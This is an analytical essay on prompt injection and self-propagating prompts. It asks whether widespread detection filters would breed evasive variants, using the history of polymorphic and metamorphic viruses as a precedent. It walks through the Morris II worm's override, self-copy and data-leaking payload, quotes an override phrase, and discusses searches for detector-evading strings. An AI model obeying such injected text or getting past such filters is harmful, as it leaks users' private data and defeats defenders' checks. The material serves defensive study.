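# Adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defenses, and whether they push self-propagating prompts toward evasion

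## Prompt injection, prompts that copy themselves, and what selection requires

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows the text as an instruction. It matters most for AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that read mail, browse the web and open files for a user, then act on what they find. An injected text that also makes the system pass it on to other systems is a self-propagating prompt, and each agent or assistant that reads it and may pass it on is a host.

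Companies try to stop prompt injections with filters, detectors and hardened prompts. Since 2024, attackers who adapt to the specific defense they face have broken most of the published ones. This raises the question of whether wide use of such defenses would favor self-propagating prompts that evade them. An earlier parallel is polymorphic malware, which followed antivirus scanning and changes its appearance with each copy but keeps the same function.

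### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the agent has opened are all in that sequence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt and d is the outside data, appended to the prompt as plain text. If p tells a coding agent to fix the issues in a bug report d, anyone who can file a report can put their own instructions into d.

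Telephone networks once had the same flaw. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch until AT&T moved the commands to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases had it too. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which set the structure of a command before any user input goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over to language models because natural language lacks the kind of grammar that lets a SQL parser tell code from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes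 the problem to the model itself, which only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions.

Developers can still mark outside text with delimiters and labels, or train a model to give it less weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters and labels useful practice but not a hard security boundary. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), attackers can trick even models trained on such separators into following planted instructions. That paper leaves open whether full separation is attainable. A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in current designs because they map instructions and data into the same vector space without enforcing a division. Even if the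 proof holds, it sets no lower limit on how rare successful injections could become, and their rarity matters a good deal for a prompt that has to succeed in host after host.

An attacker does not need access to the agent, only to something the agent will read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an online apartment listing with hidden text that makes a house-hunting agent recommend it regardless of what the user asked for, and an email that leads an agent with broad orders to "respond to overnight mail" to look for bank statements and send them out. Files can carry injections too. David C imagines a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that makes a recruiter's system approve it, and Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports a real demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot read white-on-white text in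 a document and copied it into the next one.

### One prompt through a full cycle

The researcher behind the Word demonstration has withheld its text, but an older case, the experimental email worm Morris II, is better documented. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) aimed it at email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation. Before drafting a message, such an assistant searches the user's stored mail for the emails most similar to the task and pastes them into the model's prompt.

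The worm is an email with three working parts, set between passages of harmless text. An override uses role-play to draw the model away from its original task. A copy instruction tells the model to reproduce the working parts in its answer. The payload, the part of an injected text that specifies the action the attacker wants, tells the model to list private details from the other emails in the prompt.

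The attacker sends this email to a first user, whose assistant stores it. The email has no effect until the user asks for a draft and the search retrieves it as relevant. The override then takes effect, and the model writes a normal reply followed by a copy of the working parts and a list of private details. When the user sends the result, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the cycle repeats.

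After sending the first email, the attacker does nothing more and gets nothing back. The prompt controls the draft's text but not its recipient, so the leaked details go to whoever the user was writing to. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a user who reads the draft before sending it would see the leak.

The study did not use real mailboxes. An early version tested Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, using both text and images to carry the prompts; its abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024). For the revised version of January 2025, the researchers built their own email client, ran it mostly on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and filled it with 50 sent and 50 received emails for each of 20 employees in the Enron archive.

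One experiment measured how often an outgoing email would carry the worm. The assistant wrote new emails from a subject line, expanded short drafts and answered incoming mail, 1,000 times each. With 20 stored emails in the prompt, the combined rate of retrieval, copying and payload was around 20% for replies and expanded drafts, and lower for emails written from a subject line. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new client about once every five emails. The small mailboxes inflate this estimate. Each held 101 messages, so the assistant was putting a fifth of the mailbox into every prompt. In a mailbox of several thousand, the worm would compete with far more emails for a place in the prompt.

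Another experiment followed the worm over 20 hops. The researchers arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the worm down each line, using each output as the next input. The worm both copied itself and carried out its payload more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop. That rate then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th hop, depending on how many emails were in the prompt. The researchers put the worm into each prompt themselves, so these rates exclude failures of retrieval, the least reliable step in the first experiment. With ten emails in the prompt, the rate stayed near 100% throughout with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% by the last hop with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

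The scoring was stricter for copies than for payloads. A copy counted only if it was identical to the original, so an altered copy that still worked was scored as a failure. A payload counted if it leaked at least one private item. The results show that the cycle can run in a laboratory on models from 2024, but they are not evidence that a worm has spread through public email. *AgentWorm* (2026), a later study of self-propagating attacks, claims that no earlier work had shown a fully autonomous chain in a production-scale system.

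### Recognizing an attack and containing it

A recognition-based defense relies on distinguishing malicious text from harmless text. The simplest is a filter that blocks any message containing "ignore previous instructions." David C warns against such filters because an attacker can reword the phrase endlessly. Trained detectors, warnings in an agent's instructions and trained refusals are subtler, but they also fail when the malicious text goes unrecognized.

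An isolation-based defense limits what untrusted text can cause, whether or not anything recognizes it as malicious. David C gives an example from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the user's bank statements than the stranger has. Companies combine isolation with detection. OpenAI runs automated monitors, which it can update quickly as new attacks turn up, and offers a mode in which its agent browses while logged out of the user's accounts.

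How well a defense performs depends on the attack used to test it. A static attack is one the attacker prepared without regard to the defense, typically an item from a collection of known injections. An adaptive attack is one the attacker designed or optimized against that specific defense. Studies report results as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt does. These rates can differ widely, since an attacker with a hundred attempts per scenario may succeed in nearly every scenario even if most attempts fail.

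Cohen and colleagues built a recognition-based defense that compares each draft with the emails in the prompt and raises an alarm when the two are too alike, since a worm has to repeat itself to spread. At its default setting, the detector caught every worm in the main test and raised false alarms on 2.8% of harmless drafts. With 20 unfamiliar overrides, it caught 98.8%. On a different archive, Hillary Clinton's emails, it caught 93.6%, and false alarms rose to 12.3%. These tests were static. Nobody had written the worms to beat the detector, and the researchers state that they did not test adaptive attacks. This omission is serious because the detector relies on copies staying alike, and a prompt could undermine that by changing its wording at every hop.

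### What selection requires

A prompt that changed its wording to get past a detector would be a variant, a version of a self-propagating prompt that differs in wording or form from others of the same descent. Selection among variants requires three conditions:

- **Variation.** Versions differ from one another.
- **Inheritance.** A copy resembles the version it came from.
- **Differences in the number of copies left.** Some versions leave more copies than others because of the features in which they differ.

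These three conditions require neither life nor intent, but they must all hold for the same feature. In Morris II, the opening text of the worm's emails met only two of them. The researchers tried five harmless openings in front of identical working parts. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it picked up the worm 77.1% of the time if the email opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, and 19.5% of the time if it opened with congratulations. The openings therefore varied in a way that affected how many copies each version could leave. But the copy instruction covers only the working parts, so a fresh reply replaces the opening at the next hop and the advantage is lost.

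The usual measure of copies made is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1.

- R = 2: 10 hosts infect 20 new ones, which infect 40, then 80, then 160.
- R = 0.5: 80 hosts infect 40 new ones, which infect 20, then 10, then 5.

R is roughly the number of agents that an infected agent contacts multiplied by the share of those contacts that succeed. If an agent contacts five others, R is 4.2 when 84% of the contacts succeed and 2.0 when 40% do. At Morris II's rate of 20% per email, a host would need to write to more than five uninfected correspondents while the worm was in its mailbox for R to exceed 1. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the conference version of the study, reports that each client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days.

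R therefore depends on the network's hosts and defenses as well as on the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical network with two kinds of host. The prompt would die out within either kind alone, but the two kinds keep reinfecting each other, so the growth factor for the whole network is 1.092. Isolating the network from outside and limiting what agents store reduces it to 0.381. A defense can thus end an outbreak without blocking every transmission. If R is 4.2, blocking slightly more than 76% of transmissions is enough.

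That calculation assumes that all copies are equally easy to block. Suppose instead that two variants each have an R of 4.2, and a new filter stops 80% of the first variant's copies and 20% of the second's. Their reproduction numbers fall to 0.84 and 3.36. In the third round after that, one initial host leads to an average of about 0.6 new infections if it carries the first variant and about 38 if it carries the second. The filter is a selection pressure, a condition that makes some variants leave more copies than others.

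Selection can act on copies in circulation or on the versions that authors release. In the first case, hosts alter the text as they pass it on (in-transit change), some alterations happen to get past the filter, and those versions come to dominate with no author involved. In the second, an attacker tests several versions against a filter and releases the ones it misses, or automates the search. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) automated it by having a language model rewrite candidate prompts over successive generations and scoring each by how well it spread. The two kinds of selection need different evidence. For example, an author who saw the Morris II retrieval rates would choose the Enron paragraph for the next release, although the worm's own copies lose it after a single hop.

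## The case that filters breed evasive prompts: the precedent of antivirus scanning

The main evidence that filters favor evasion comes from computer viruses, programs that spread by attaching copies of themselves to other programs. Antivirus companies improved their scanners several times during the 1990s, and virus writers found a way around each improvement. The argument is that prompts will follow the same pattern, perhaps faster.

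### Signatures and encrypted viruses

The first viruses that infected program files made exact copies of themselves, so antivirus researchers could identify each virus by its signature, a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to it and present in every copy. Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus maker Symantec, writes in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997) that the first antivirus programs did little more than search every file for a list of signatures. As the list grew, scanners saved time by searching only where viruses usually sat, such as the two ends of a file or the instructions that run first.

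A signature works only if every copy of the virus contains it, and encryption was the easiest way to prevent that. An encrypted virus scrambles its main body and carries a short routine, called a decryptor, that unscrambles the body when someone runs the infected program. *Hunting For Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) names Cascade as one of the first DOS viruses to do this. Most encrypted viruses used a new key for each infection, so the scrambled body differed in every copy and signatures taken from the body stopped matching.

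The decryptor has to run first, so the virus cannot encrypt it. In Cascade and similar viruses, the decryptor was the same in every copy, so researchers took their signatures from it. Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006) describes such viruses as relatively easy to detect for this reason. But decryptors are short, and short signatures are more likely to turn up in harmless programs. To confirm a match, some scanners tried to undo the encryption, a technique called x-raying.

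Skulason works through an example of x-raying in *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses*. The researcher knows what eight bytes of the virus's body should be and compares them with the eight scrambled bytes in a suspect file. Combining the two sequences gives eight numbers, each 7 higher than the one before. The virus must have used a key that rises by 7 with every byte, so the scanner can unscramble the rest without looking at the decryptor. This works only for simple encryption, and a virus author could defeat it by adding a second layer.

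### Polymorphic viruses

In 1990 Mark Washburn rewrote an existing virus, Vienna, so that the decryptor changed as well. *1990 The Game Gets More Complex* describes the result, 1260, as the first polymorphic virus. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* instead names Flip, from July 1990, but Virus Bulletin (1990) had already published a dissection of 1260 in March. A listing in course slides from the University of Virginia (2021) shows one of 1260's techniques, which was to mix instructions that contribute nothing to the decryption with the ones that do.

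The longest string of bytes shared by all copies of 1260 was two bytes, and Washburn later reduced this to one. A two-byte string is useless as a signature because it occurs by chance in many files. To detect 1260, a scanner had to apply a series of logical tests to determine whether the bytes it was scanning could be one of the virus's decryptors.

Skulason describes the methods scanner makers tried and how virus authors could counter them. A scanner could use a wildcard to allow for one instruction that varied, so authors inserted do-nothing instructions at random places. If the scanner allowed for gaps of any length, authors could reorder the instructions or swap one encryption operation for another. To detect Whale, a virus that appeared in 1990, scanner makers used a large set of separate search strings, but authors could defeat this method by giving a virus so many possible forms that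 the set became unmanageable.

One antivirus company obtained the samples of a polymorphic virus that a product review was going to use, and it seems to have added search strings for those samples alone. Its scanner scored 100% in the review, but a later examination found that it detected only 5% of the variants the virus could produce. Static tests of prompt-injection filters can overstate detection rates in the same way, even when nobody is cheating.

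Writing a polymorphic virus took skill until an author known as the Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine (MtE), a 2,048-byte module that other authors could build into their own viruses. At each infection, it produced a new decryptor and a matching encryption routine. *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review*, which includes a 1992 report by Tarkan Yetiser, dates the release to 1991 and says that 33 viruses used the engine. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* dates the release to 1992 and says that researchers had identified 50 mutation engines by mid-1996, 13 of them in circulation among ordinary users.

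When Vesselin Bontchev tested scanners on MtE viruses, most missed some infected files, in some cases as many as 10%. Ször and Ferrie point out that the undetected share can grow with repeated scans. A user restores the files that the scanner caught from a backup, the virus infects them again, and another tenth of them take a form the scanner misses. If the virus reinfects every restored file before the next scan, the undetected share reaches about 65% after ten rounds and 90% after 22.

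This is a form of selection that needs no inheritance. An MtE virus gives each new copy a fresh decryptor, so a copy that escapes the scanner does not pass its own decryptor on. Undetected copies pile up only because the scanner removes the others. The same could happen in an agent's mailbox or memory if a filter repeatedly deleted the prompts it recognized and left the rest.

To detect MtE, scanner makers assumed that a file was infected and stepped through its first instructions. If they found one that MtE could never have produced, they cleared the file. This test would have been useless against an engine that used every available instruction.

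### Emulation and metamorphic viruses

All of these viruses still had one fixed part, the decrypted body. In the mid-1990s, scanners began to exploit this through emulation, also called generic decryption. The scanner runs the suspect program in a simulated computer, where it can do no harm, and lets the decryptor unscramble the body. It then searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature, which works even if the decryptor can take billions of forms.

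Emulation moved the advantage back to the defenders. Nachenberg writes that it let a researcher add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours, while the virus's author had often spent weeks or months on the engine. He considered the polymorphic threat under control but warned that emulation could not catch every virus.

One difficulty was deciding when the scanner should stop. Stopping too soon meant missing a virus whose decryptor began with a long run of do-nothing instructions, but continuing too long made the scanner too slow to use. In its paper, Symantec anticipated other tricks, such as a virus that decrypts itself only half the time, or only after the user presses a certain key.

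Metamorphic viruses went further and had no fixed body at all. When Skulason wrote his survey, a virus that replaced its own instructions with equivalent ones was only a theoretical possibility. Ször and Ferrie describe several that appeared between 1998 and 2001:

- **Regswap** (December 1998) kept the same instructions but used different registers, the processor's small storage slots, in each generation. Search strings with wildcards could still catch it.
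- **Ghost** (May 2000) shuffled its ten subroutines, which gives 3,628,800 possible orders. Search strings could still catch it as well.
- **Zperm** (from June 2000) added and removed filler and jumps between its instructions, and never rebuilt a constant body in memory. No search string could find it, either in the file or in memory.
- **Zmist** (2001) took the host program apart, moved its code aside to make room for its own, and put the program back together.

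Emulation alone does not expose Zperm or Zmist, because neither ever has a constant body for the scanner to capture. Researchers could still detect them by translating the file back into individual instructions, ignoring the filler and checking the order of what remained, which Ször and Ferrie call comparatively easy for Zmist. Cruder methods produced false alarms. One flagged any file with a data section at least 32 KB larger in memory than on disk, which is also true of some compressed programs.

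### How far scanning caused this

People in the antivirus business believed that their own products had driven the change. Skulason writes that virus writers made polymorphic viruses mainly to defeat scanners, and Nachenberg attributes the growing sophistication of viruses at least partly to antivirus producers. He names the arrival of new computing platforms as the other main source of change in the abstract of a later talk, *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution*.

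This is testimony from insiders, and we can't observe how viruses would have evolved in the 1990s without scanners. The match between each kind of evasion and the defense it beat is better evidence. Some users relied on integrity checkers, which compare each program with a record of its clean version and report any change. Polymorphism doesn't help against these checkers, because they detect added code whatever it looks like. Skulason notes that slow viruses, a different group, gave integrity checkers real trouble, although scanners caught them easily. If polymorphism had been a general improvement in viruses, it should have helped against both scanners and integrity checkers.

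However, few viruses were polymorphic. According to Symantec, they made up about 5% of the more than 8,000 viruses known in 1996, and only 20 were circulating among users, up from 16 a year earlier. But two of those 20, One Half and Natas, were among the 20 most common viruses of any kind.

Evasion did not increase steadily either. Ször and Ferrie write that the complexity of DOS viruses peaked in 1996, and that when Windows took over, virus writers had to go back to much simpler code while they learned to infect it. A change of platform can make years of accumulated tricks useless, and a new generation of language models might do the same to prompts tuned to the old one.

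### What the proofs about detection show

Computer scientists have also proved limits that apply to any virus scanner, not only to those that failed in the past. Fred Cohen (1987), who defined the computer virus as a security problem, first showed that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus.

Suppose a perfect detector exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the answer is "harmless" and does nothing if the answer is "virus." Either answer would be wrong. Every detector therefore makes at least one mistake, but the proof does not establish how many it makes or how serious they are. The defender can also choose which kind of mistake to accept, since a scanner that flags every file never misses a virus.

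Cohen's result still allows each individual virus to have its own perfect detector. David Chess and Steve White ruled this out in 2000 by showing that no program can detect some viruses without error, even if the programmer has the virus's full code. According to Spinellis's summary, such a virus can evolve to contain a copy of the detection program. The result applies only to error-free detectors. A detector that accepts some false alarms can still catch every form of the virus.

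Spinellis studied a case closer to what scanners do, in which the virus is known and its length is limited. He proved that identifying it reliably is NP-complete. No one knows a method for such a problem that stays fast as the problem grows. Finding one would also give a fast way to solve a large family of other hard problems, including satisfiability, which is deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a given logical formula true.

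The proof turns a formula into a virus that carries the formula, a counter and a marker that starts out as false. Each time the virus copies itself, it tests the combination of values that corresponds to the counter, sets the marker to true if the formula holds, and adds one to the counter. The formula "(A or B) and not A" has two variables and therefore four combinations. After four generations the marker is true, because the formula holds when A is false and B is true. A detector that could quickly determine whether a program with a true marker and a finished counter descends from the original virus could also determine whether any combination makes the formula true, without going through the combinations, and it could do so for any formula.

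Spinellis also offers a solution, which is to flag every program with this virus's general structure, whatever the marker and counter contain. Such a scanner runs quickly and catches every copy, though it also flags a few programs that look like the virus but could never have descended from it. Users would probably accept these false positives.

So the theorems rule out perfect filters, but nobody needs a filter to be perfect. The argument about prompts depends on whether filters with a tolerable rate of false alarms leave gaps that attackers can find. Spinellis similarly asks, without answering, whether mutation could eventually force virus scanners either to flag many legitimate files or to miss real infections. For prompt injection, this is a question for experiments, and adaptive attacks have so far broken most of the published defenses they targeted.

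### From viruses to prompts

The argument that filters breed evasive prompts has five premises:

1. Companies install recognition-based defenses on a large share of hosts.
2. Each of these defenses misses some wordings that still work on the host.
3. Some of those wordings come into existence, whether an author writes them, an automated search finds them or a host produces them while copying.
4. Later copies or releases keep the feature that made the defense miss them.
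5. That feature reduces a prompt's spread by less than the defense would have.

If all five hold, the share of circulating prompts that are evasive rises as companies install more filters, even if each filter works exactly as its maker promised.

The history supports the first premise well. Ször and Ferrie describe scanning as the solution the market accepted despite its drawbacks, and alternatives such as integrity checking never became as popular. Prompt filters have the same commercial appeal, because a company can add one without redesigning its product or removing any of its abilities.

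Prompts may also be easier to disguise than viruses were. Nachenberg explains that random changes to a virus's code were impractical because most altered copies would crash the host program. Polymorphic viruses therefore carried an engine that produced only working decryptors, rather than mutating in the strict sense. The engine was often far more complex than the virus itself. By contrast, someone can change most of a prompt's words without changing what it asks for, and any capable language model can do the rewriting, including the one the prompt has just infected.

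Emulation, the technique that brought polymorphic viruses under control, also has no exact equivalent for prompts. It worked because a polymorphic virus had to restore the same body before it could act. A reworded prompt never has to return to a fixed wording, so in this respect it is closer to Zperm than to 1260. A defender could run a suspect message on a test model to see what it does, but a prompt can be written to act only under certain conditions, which is the problem Symantec described. The meaning of the request does stay constant, however, and a detector that recognized that meaning in any wording would undermine the second premise.

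Different writers defend different parts of this argument. David C warns that an attacker can reword a blocked phrase endlessly, which supports the second premise. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to the self-propagating prompts the researchers had bred. They still expect larger and more capable networks of agents to give virulent "strains" more opportunity to evolve. They also expect that prompts that spread by persuading agents will matter more as developers close off easier routes.

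In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler expects an attacker to stockpile injections that work on leading models and release them once enough people have AI reading their mail. He sees a contest between defenses and increasingly capable, unrestricted open models, and he is pessimistic about the defenders' chances. The argument that the filters themselves would select among variants comes from the antivirus precedent; neither Miessler nor Papadopoulos and colleagues make it.

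### A model with two variants

Simple arithmetic shows how a filter could turn the weaker of two variants into the winner. The numbers are invented. Suppose that on unfiltered hosts a plain variant has a reproduction number of 1.5 and an evasive one has 1.2, because the wording that gets past the filter is a little worse at spreading. The filter stops 90% of the plain variant's copies and 10% of the evasive variant's. If a share c of hosts has the filter, and these hosts are spread evenly through the network, the reproduction numbers are:

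- Plain variant: R = 1.5 × (1 − 0.9c)
- Evasive variant: R = 1.2 × (1 − 0.1c)

| Share of hosts with the filter | R, plain variant | R, evasive variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 25% | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 0.825 | 1.14 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 1.11 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 1.08 |

With no filter, the evasive variant spreads a fifth less than the plain variant in each generation, or round of infection. When more than about 24% of hosts have the filter, the evasive variant spreads faster. Above about 37%, the plain variant starts to die out, while the evasive variant keeps growing even when every host has the filter.

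Now suppose companies put the filter on half of all hosts when 100,000 hosts are infected, 100 of them with the evasive variant. The ratio of evasive to plain infections then rises by a factor of 1.14 / 0.825, or about 1.38, each generation, so the two variants are equally common after about 22 generations.

By then the total has fallen 97%, from 100,000 infected hosts to about 3,200, which is close to its lowest point. Anyone counting infections at this stage could reasonably conclude that the filter had worked. If there are still plenty of uninfected hosts, the total is back at 100,000 by about the 53rd generation, and almost all of those infections are evasive.

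This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the evasive variant already exists when the filter arrives. Without the 100 hosts that already carry it, the plain variant dies out, but only after infecting about 470,000 more hosts, and each of those infections could produce an evasive version through a copying change. Most new evasive lines would still soon die out by chance. About 24% would survive if the number of hosts that each infected host goes on to infect follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent chance events. The outbreak therefore has only about a 10% chance of recovering at one evasive change per million copies, and about a 67% chance at one per 100,000.

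The second assumption is that copies of the evasive variant keep the evasive feature. If some revert to the plain wording, the number of evasive copies grows more slowly. With half of all hosts filtered, that number starts to fall once more than about 12% of copies revert. The opening text of the Morris II emails disappeared at every hop, so an opening that got past a filter would have protected only the first email.

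In this model, the evasive variant would still grow at half coverage even if evasion lowered its R on unfiltered hosts to about 1.05, 30% below the plain variant's.

With computer viruses, human authors met both conditions. The Dark Avenger wrote the Mutation Engine, so the ability to change appearance didn't have to arise from a chance copying error. Each virus that carried the engine passed on an exact copy of it under the encryption, so its descendants could also change their appearance.

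## Three replies: evasion is written by authors, it is costly, and some defenses do not depend on recognition

Mark Washburn wrote 1260 and the Dark Avenger wrote the Mutation Engine. Neither arose from a copying error, so critics can object that the history of antivirus scanning shows how people respond when a defense gets in their way, not how self-propagating prompts would change without human help. Other critics accept that prompts could become evasive but argue that the drawbacks of evasion outweigh its benefits. A third group would rely on defenses that work the same way however well an attacker disguises the text.

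### Authors write the evasion

Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, compared computer viruses with a list of properties of living things, including the ability to evolve. He concluded that no computer virus evolves in the usual sense, by which he means changing in function or attributes. Polymorphic viruses therefore don't count as evolving, and even the pattern of their changes comes from the person who wrote the engine.

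Some IBM PC viruses had more than a dozen variants, with differences ranging from two or three instructions to new messages, triggers and ways of replicating. Spafford attributes these variants to programmers who wanted to get past antivirus software or cause different damage. In one odd case he mentions, two strains of a Macintosh virus combined to form infections unlike either parent, but the offspring usually could not reproduce.

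Spafford thought someone could in principle program a virus to evolve. He expected such a virus to be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it would infect, and probably larger than the operating system, so it might never run on enough computers to evolve.

Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, examined what malware would need to evolve without human help. Attackers created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007, and as far as the researchers knew, people had engineered all the new viruses. They distinguish "cryptic" variation, which changes only how a virus looks, from functional variation, which changes what it does. A defense that detects a virus by its behavior also catches its cryptic variants, because they behave the same way.

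They also claim that no variant can reproduce more successfully than another unless the variants differ in function. This is true when the defense monitors behavior, but not when it scans code. Copies of MtE viruses differed only in appearance, yet some survived scans that removed the rest. For prompts, the distinction between function and appearance therefore matters only if a filter responds to the requested action rather than the wording.

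The main obstacle to unaided evolution was again the fragility of machine code. Iliopoulos and colleagues put the ideal share of neutral mutations, which leave a program working about as well as before, at 10% to 40%. At that rate, a line of copies can accumulate changes until a useful one turns up. Programming languages built for artificial-life experiments tolerate mutation at roughly that level, but the instruction set of ordinary PCs tolerates very little. If 30% of changes are survivable, about one line in 400 survives five changes in a row, compared with about one in 320 billion if only 0.5% are.

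To get around this, they propose a virus that borrows whole working functions from the operating system or other programs. Most borrowed functions would not harm the virus, and occasionally one would make it look like a legitimate program. They knew of some failed attempts at self-evolving malware but no successful ones.

They also report accidents that count against Spafford's claim that programmers are the only source of change. Random damage to a nonessential part of the CIH virus produced a variant that most scanners missed and that could still replicate. An error in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are written in the scripting language of documents. Many survived because the original virus contained an instruction for Word to continue after an error, so a damaged copy could still spread if one copying command was intact.

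Prompts tolerate rewording, so they are probably closer to Word macros than to machine code. Spafford's objection about size doesn't apply to them either, because a prompt can use the host to change itself and doesn't have to carry the code for doing so, as his evolving virus did.

If only authors produce evasive variants, the supply depends on how many authors there are and how closely they follow the defenses, not on how many hosts are infected. A prompt whose author has lost interest would never adapt, and one good filter update could stop it. In the model with two variants, an outbreak that began with no evasive copies could then recover only if an author released an evasive variant.

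But authors do release new versions. Spafford writes that programmers changed viruses mostly to make them harder to find, and *Taking the redpill* (2011), which experiments with artificial evolution in PC programs, describes malware as under continuous selective pressure from antivirus scanners. Human authorship rules out evolution by copying alone, but selection can still act on the versions that people write.

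### Evasion has a price

A prompt that gets past a filter reaches the model but may not affect it. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, counts an attack as successful if the detector labels it harmless, and deliberately leaves open whether the text would then affect the model. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) treats such a miss as only a disagreement with a label until the attack is shown to work. Biswas tested this by running injections on two open models and subtracting the rate at which the models behaved the same way without an injection. Critics can fairly say that counting evasions without this check overstates the danger.

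A self-propagating prompt has to do more than an ordinary injection. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, built an automated search for prompts that still work after agents summarize or paraphrase them. It had four objectives:

- **Persistence.** The host saves the text or something with the same meaning.
- **Propagation.** The host passes it on.
- **Effect.** The text still changes what the host does.
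- **Retention.** Any names or file references the attack needs are still there.

Getting past a filter would be a fifth requirement. If a rewording that passes the filter has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the other four, only about 41% of such rewordings will meet all four. This is a serious drawback when hosts change the prompt by accident, because the failures are copies already in circulation. It is a smaller drawback for an author, who can test many rewordings in private and release one that works.

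A harmful payload also tends to hinder a prompt's spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that prompts promoting harmful beliefs generally spread less well than prompts promoting harmless ones, although some harmful prompts still spread. A variant that lost its payload might therefore leave more copies. Iliopoulos and colleagues similarly suggest that malware evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as evolution often does in biology.

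The more easily a prompt spreads, the more evasion must reduce its spread to stop the evasive variant from growing. In the model with two variants, a reduction of about 30% was enough to stop the evasive variant at half coverage. If the plain variant's R on unfiltered hosts were 3 instead of 1.5, the evasive variant could lose almost 65% and still grow. The argument that evasion reduces spread is therefore strongest for prompts that barely spread in the first place.

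*Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a search for strings that meet two demands at once, in attacks on AI agents that analyze software. The search tried to maximize

log(1 − P(malicious)) + λ log P(target response)

The first term rewards a string that the detector classifies as harmless, the second rewards one that makes the agent give the attacker's chosen response, and λ sets the weight of the second. The researchers ran the search with λ at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and none of the runs found a string that got past the detector.

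With λ set to 0, the second term disappears and the search only had to get past the detector, but it still failed. This suggests that the detector was strong or the search was weak, rather than that evasion and effectiveness conflict. The result is relevant to whether a search can find evasive strings, but it can't show how much effectiveness they would lose.

OpenAI argues that a defender can keep making attacks more difficult. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to attack the company's own browser agent through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This automated attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the injection before finalizing it. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked. The company tries to find and counter evasive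 attacks before anyone else discovers them, relying on its access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, its knowledge of its own defenses and its computing power.

The strongest result so far is in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), named after an automated attacker that the company trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model trained on GPT‑Red's attacks, failed on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. But the training and test attacks came from the same attacker, and other attackers may use different methods. In its 2025 post, OpenAI claims that attacks will become more expensive, but it expects adversaries to keep adapting and considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

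### Some defenses give disguise nothing to gain

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) concedes that filters placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch fully developed attacks. Detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company therefore also tries to limit what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-support worker whose employer assumes that some customers will lie and so caps the refunds the worker can issue.

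OpenAI divides an attack into a source, a way to influence the agent, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. A check called Safe Url is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send out information from a conversation. The system then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. A more persuasive injection might deceive the model more often, but the check would still apply.

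To stop a self-propagating prompt, a defense has to control the abilities the prompt uses to copy itself. *AgentWorm* compares two controls. Restricting which commands an agent could run blocked the payloads but left the prompt's persistence and spread almost unchanged. Running the agent's tools in a temporary container stopped the whole cycle, because changes to the agent's instruction file never reached the real file. The container worked regardless of the payload, but none of the deployments the researchers observed had it switched on. A defense that few companies use does little to offset the pressure toward evasion from widely used filters.

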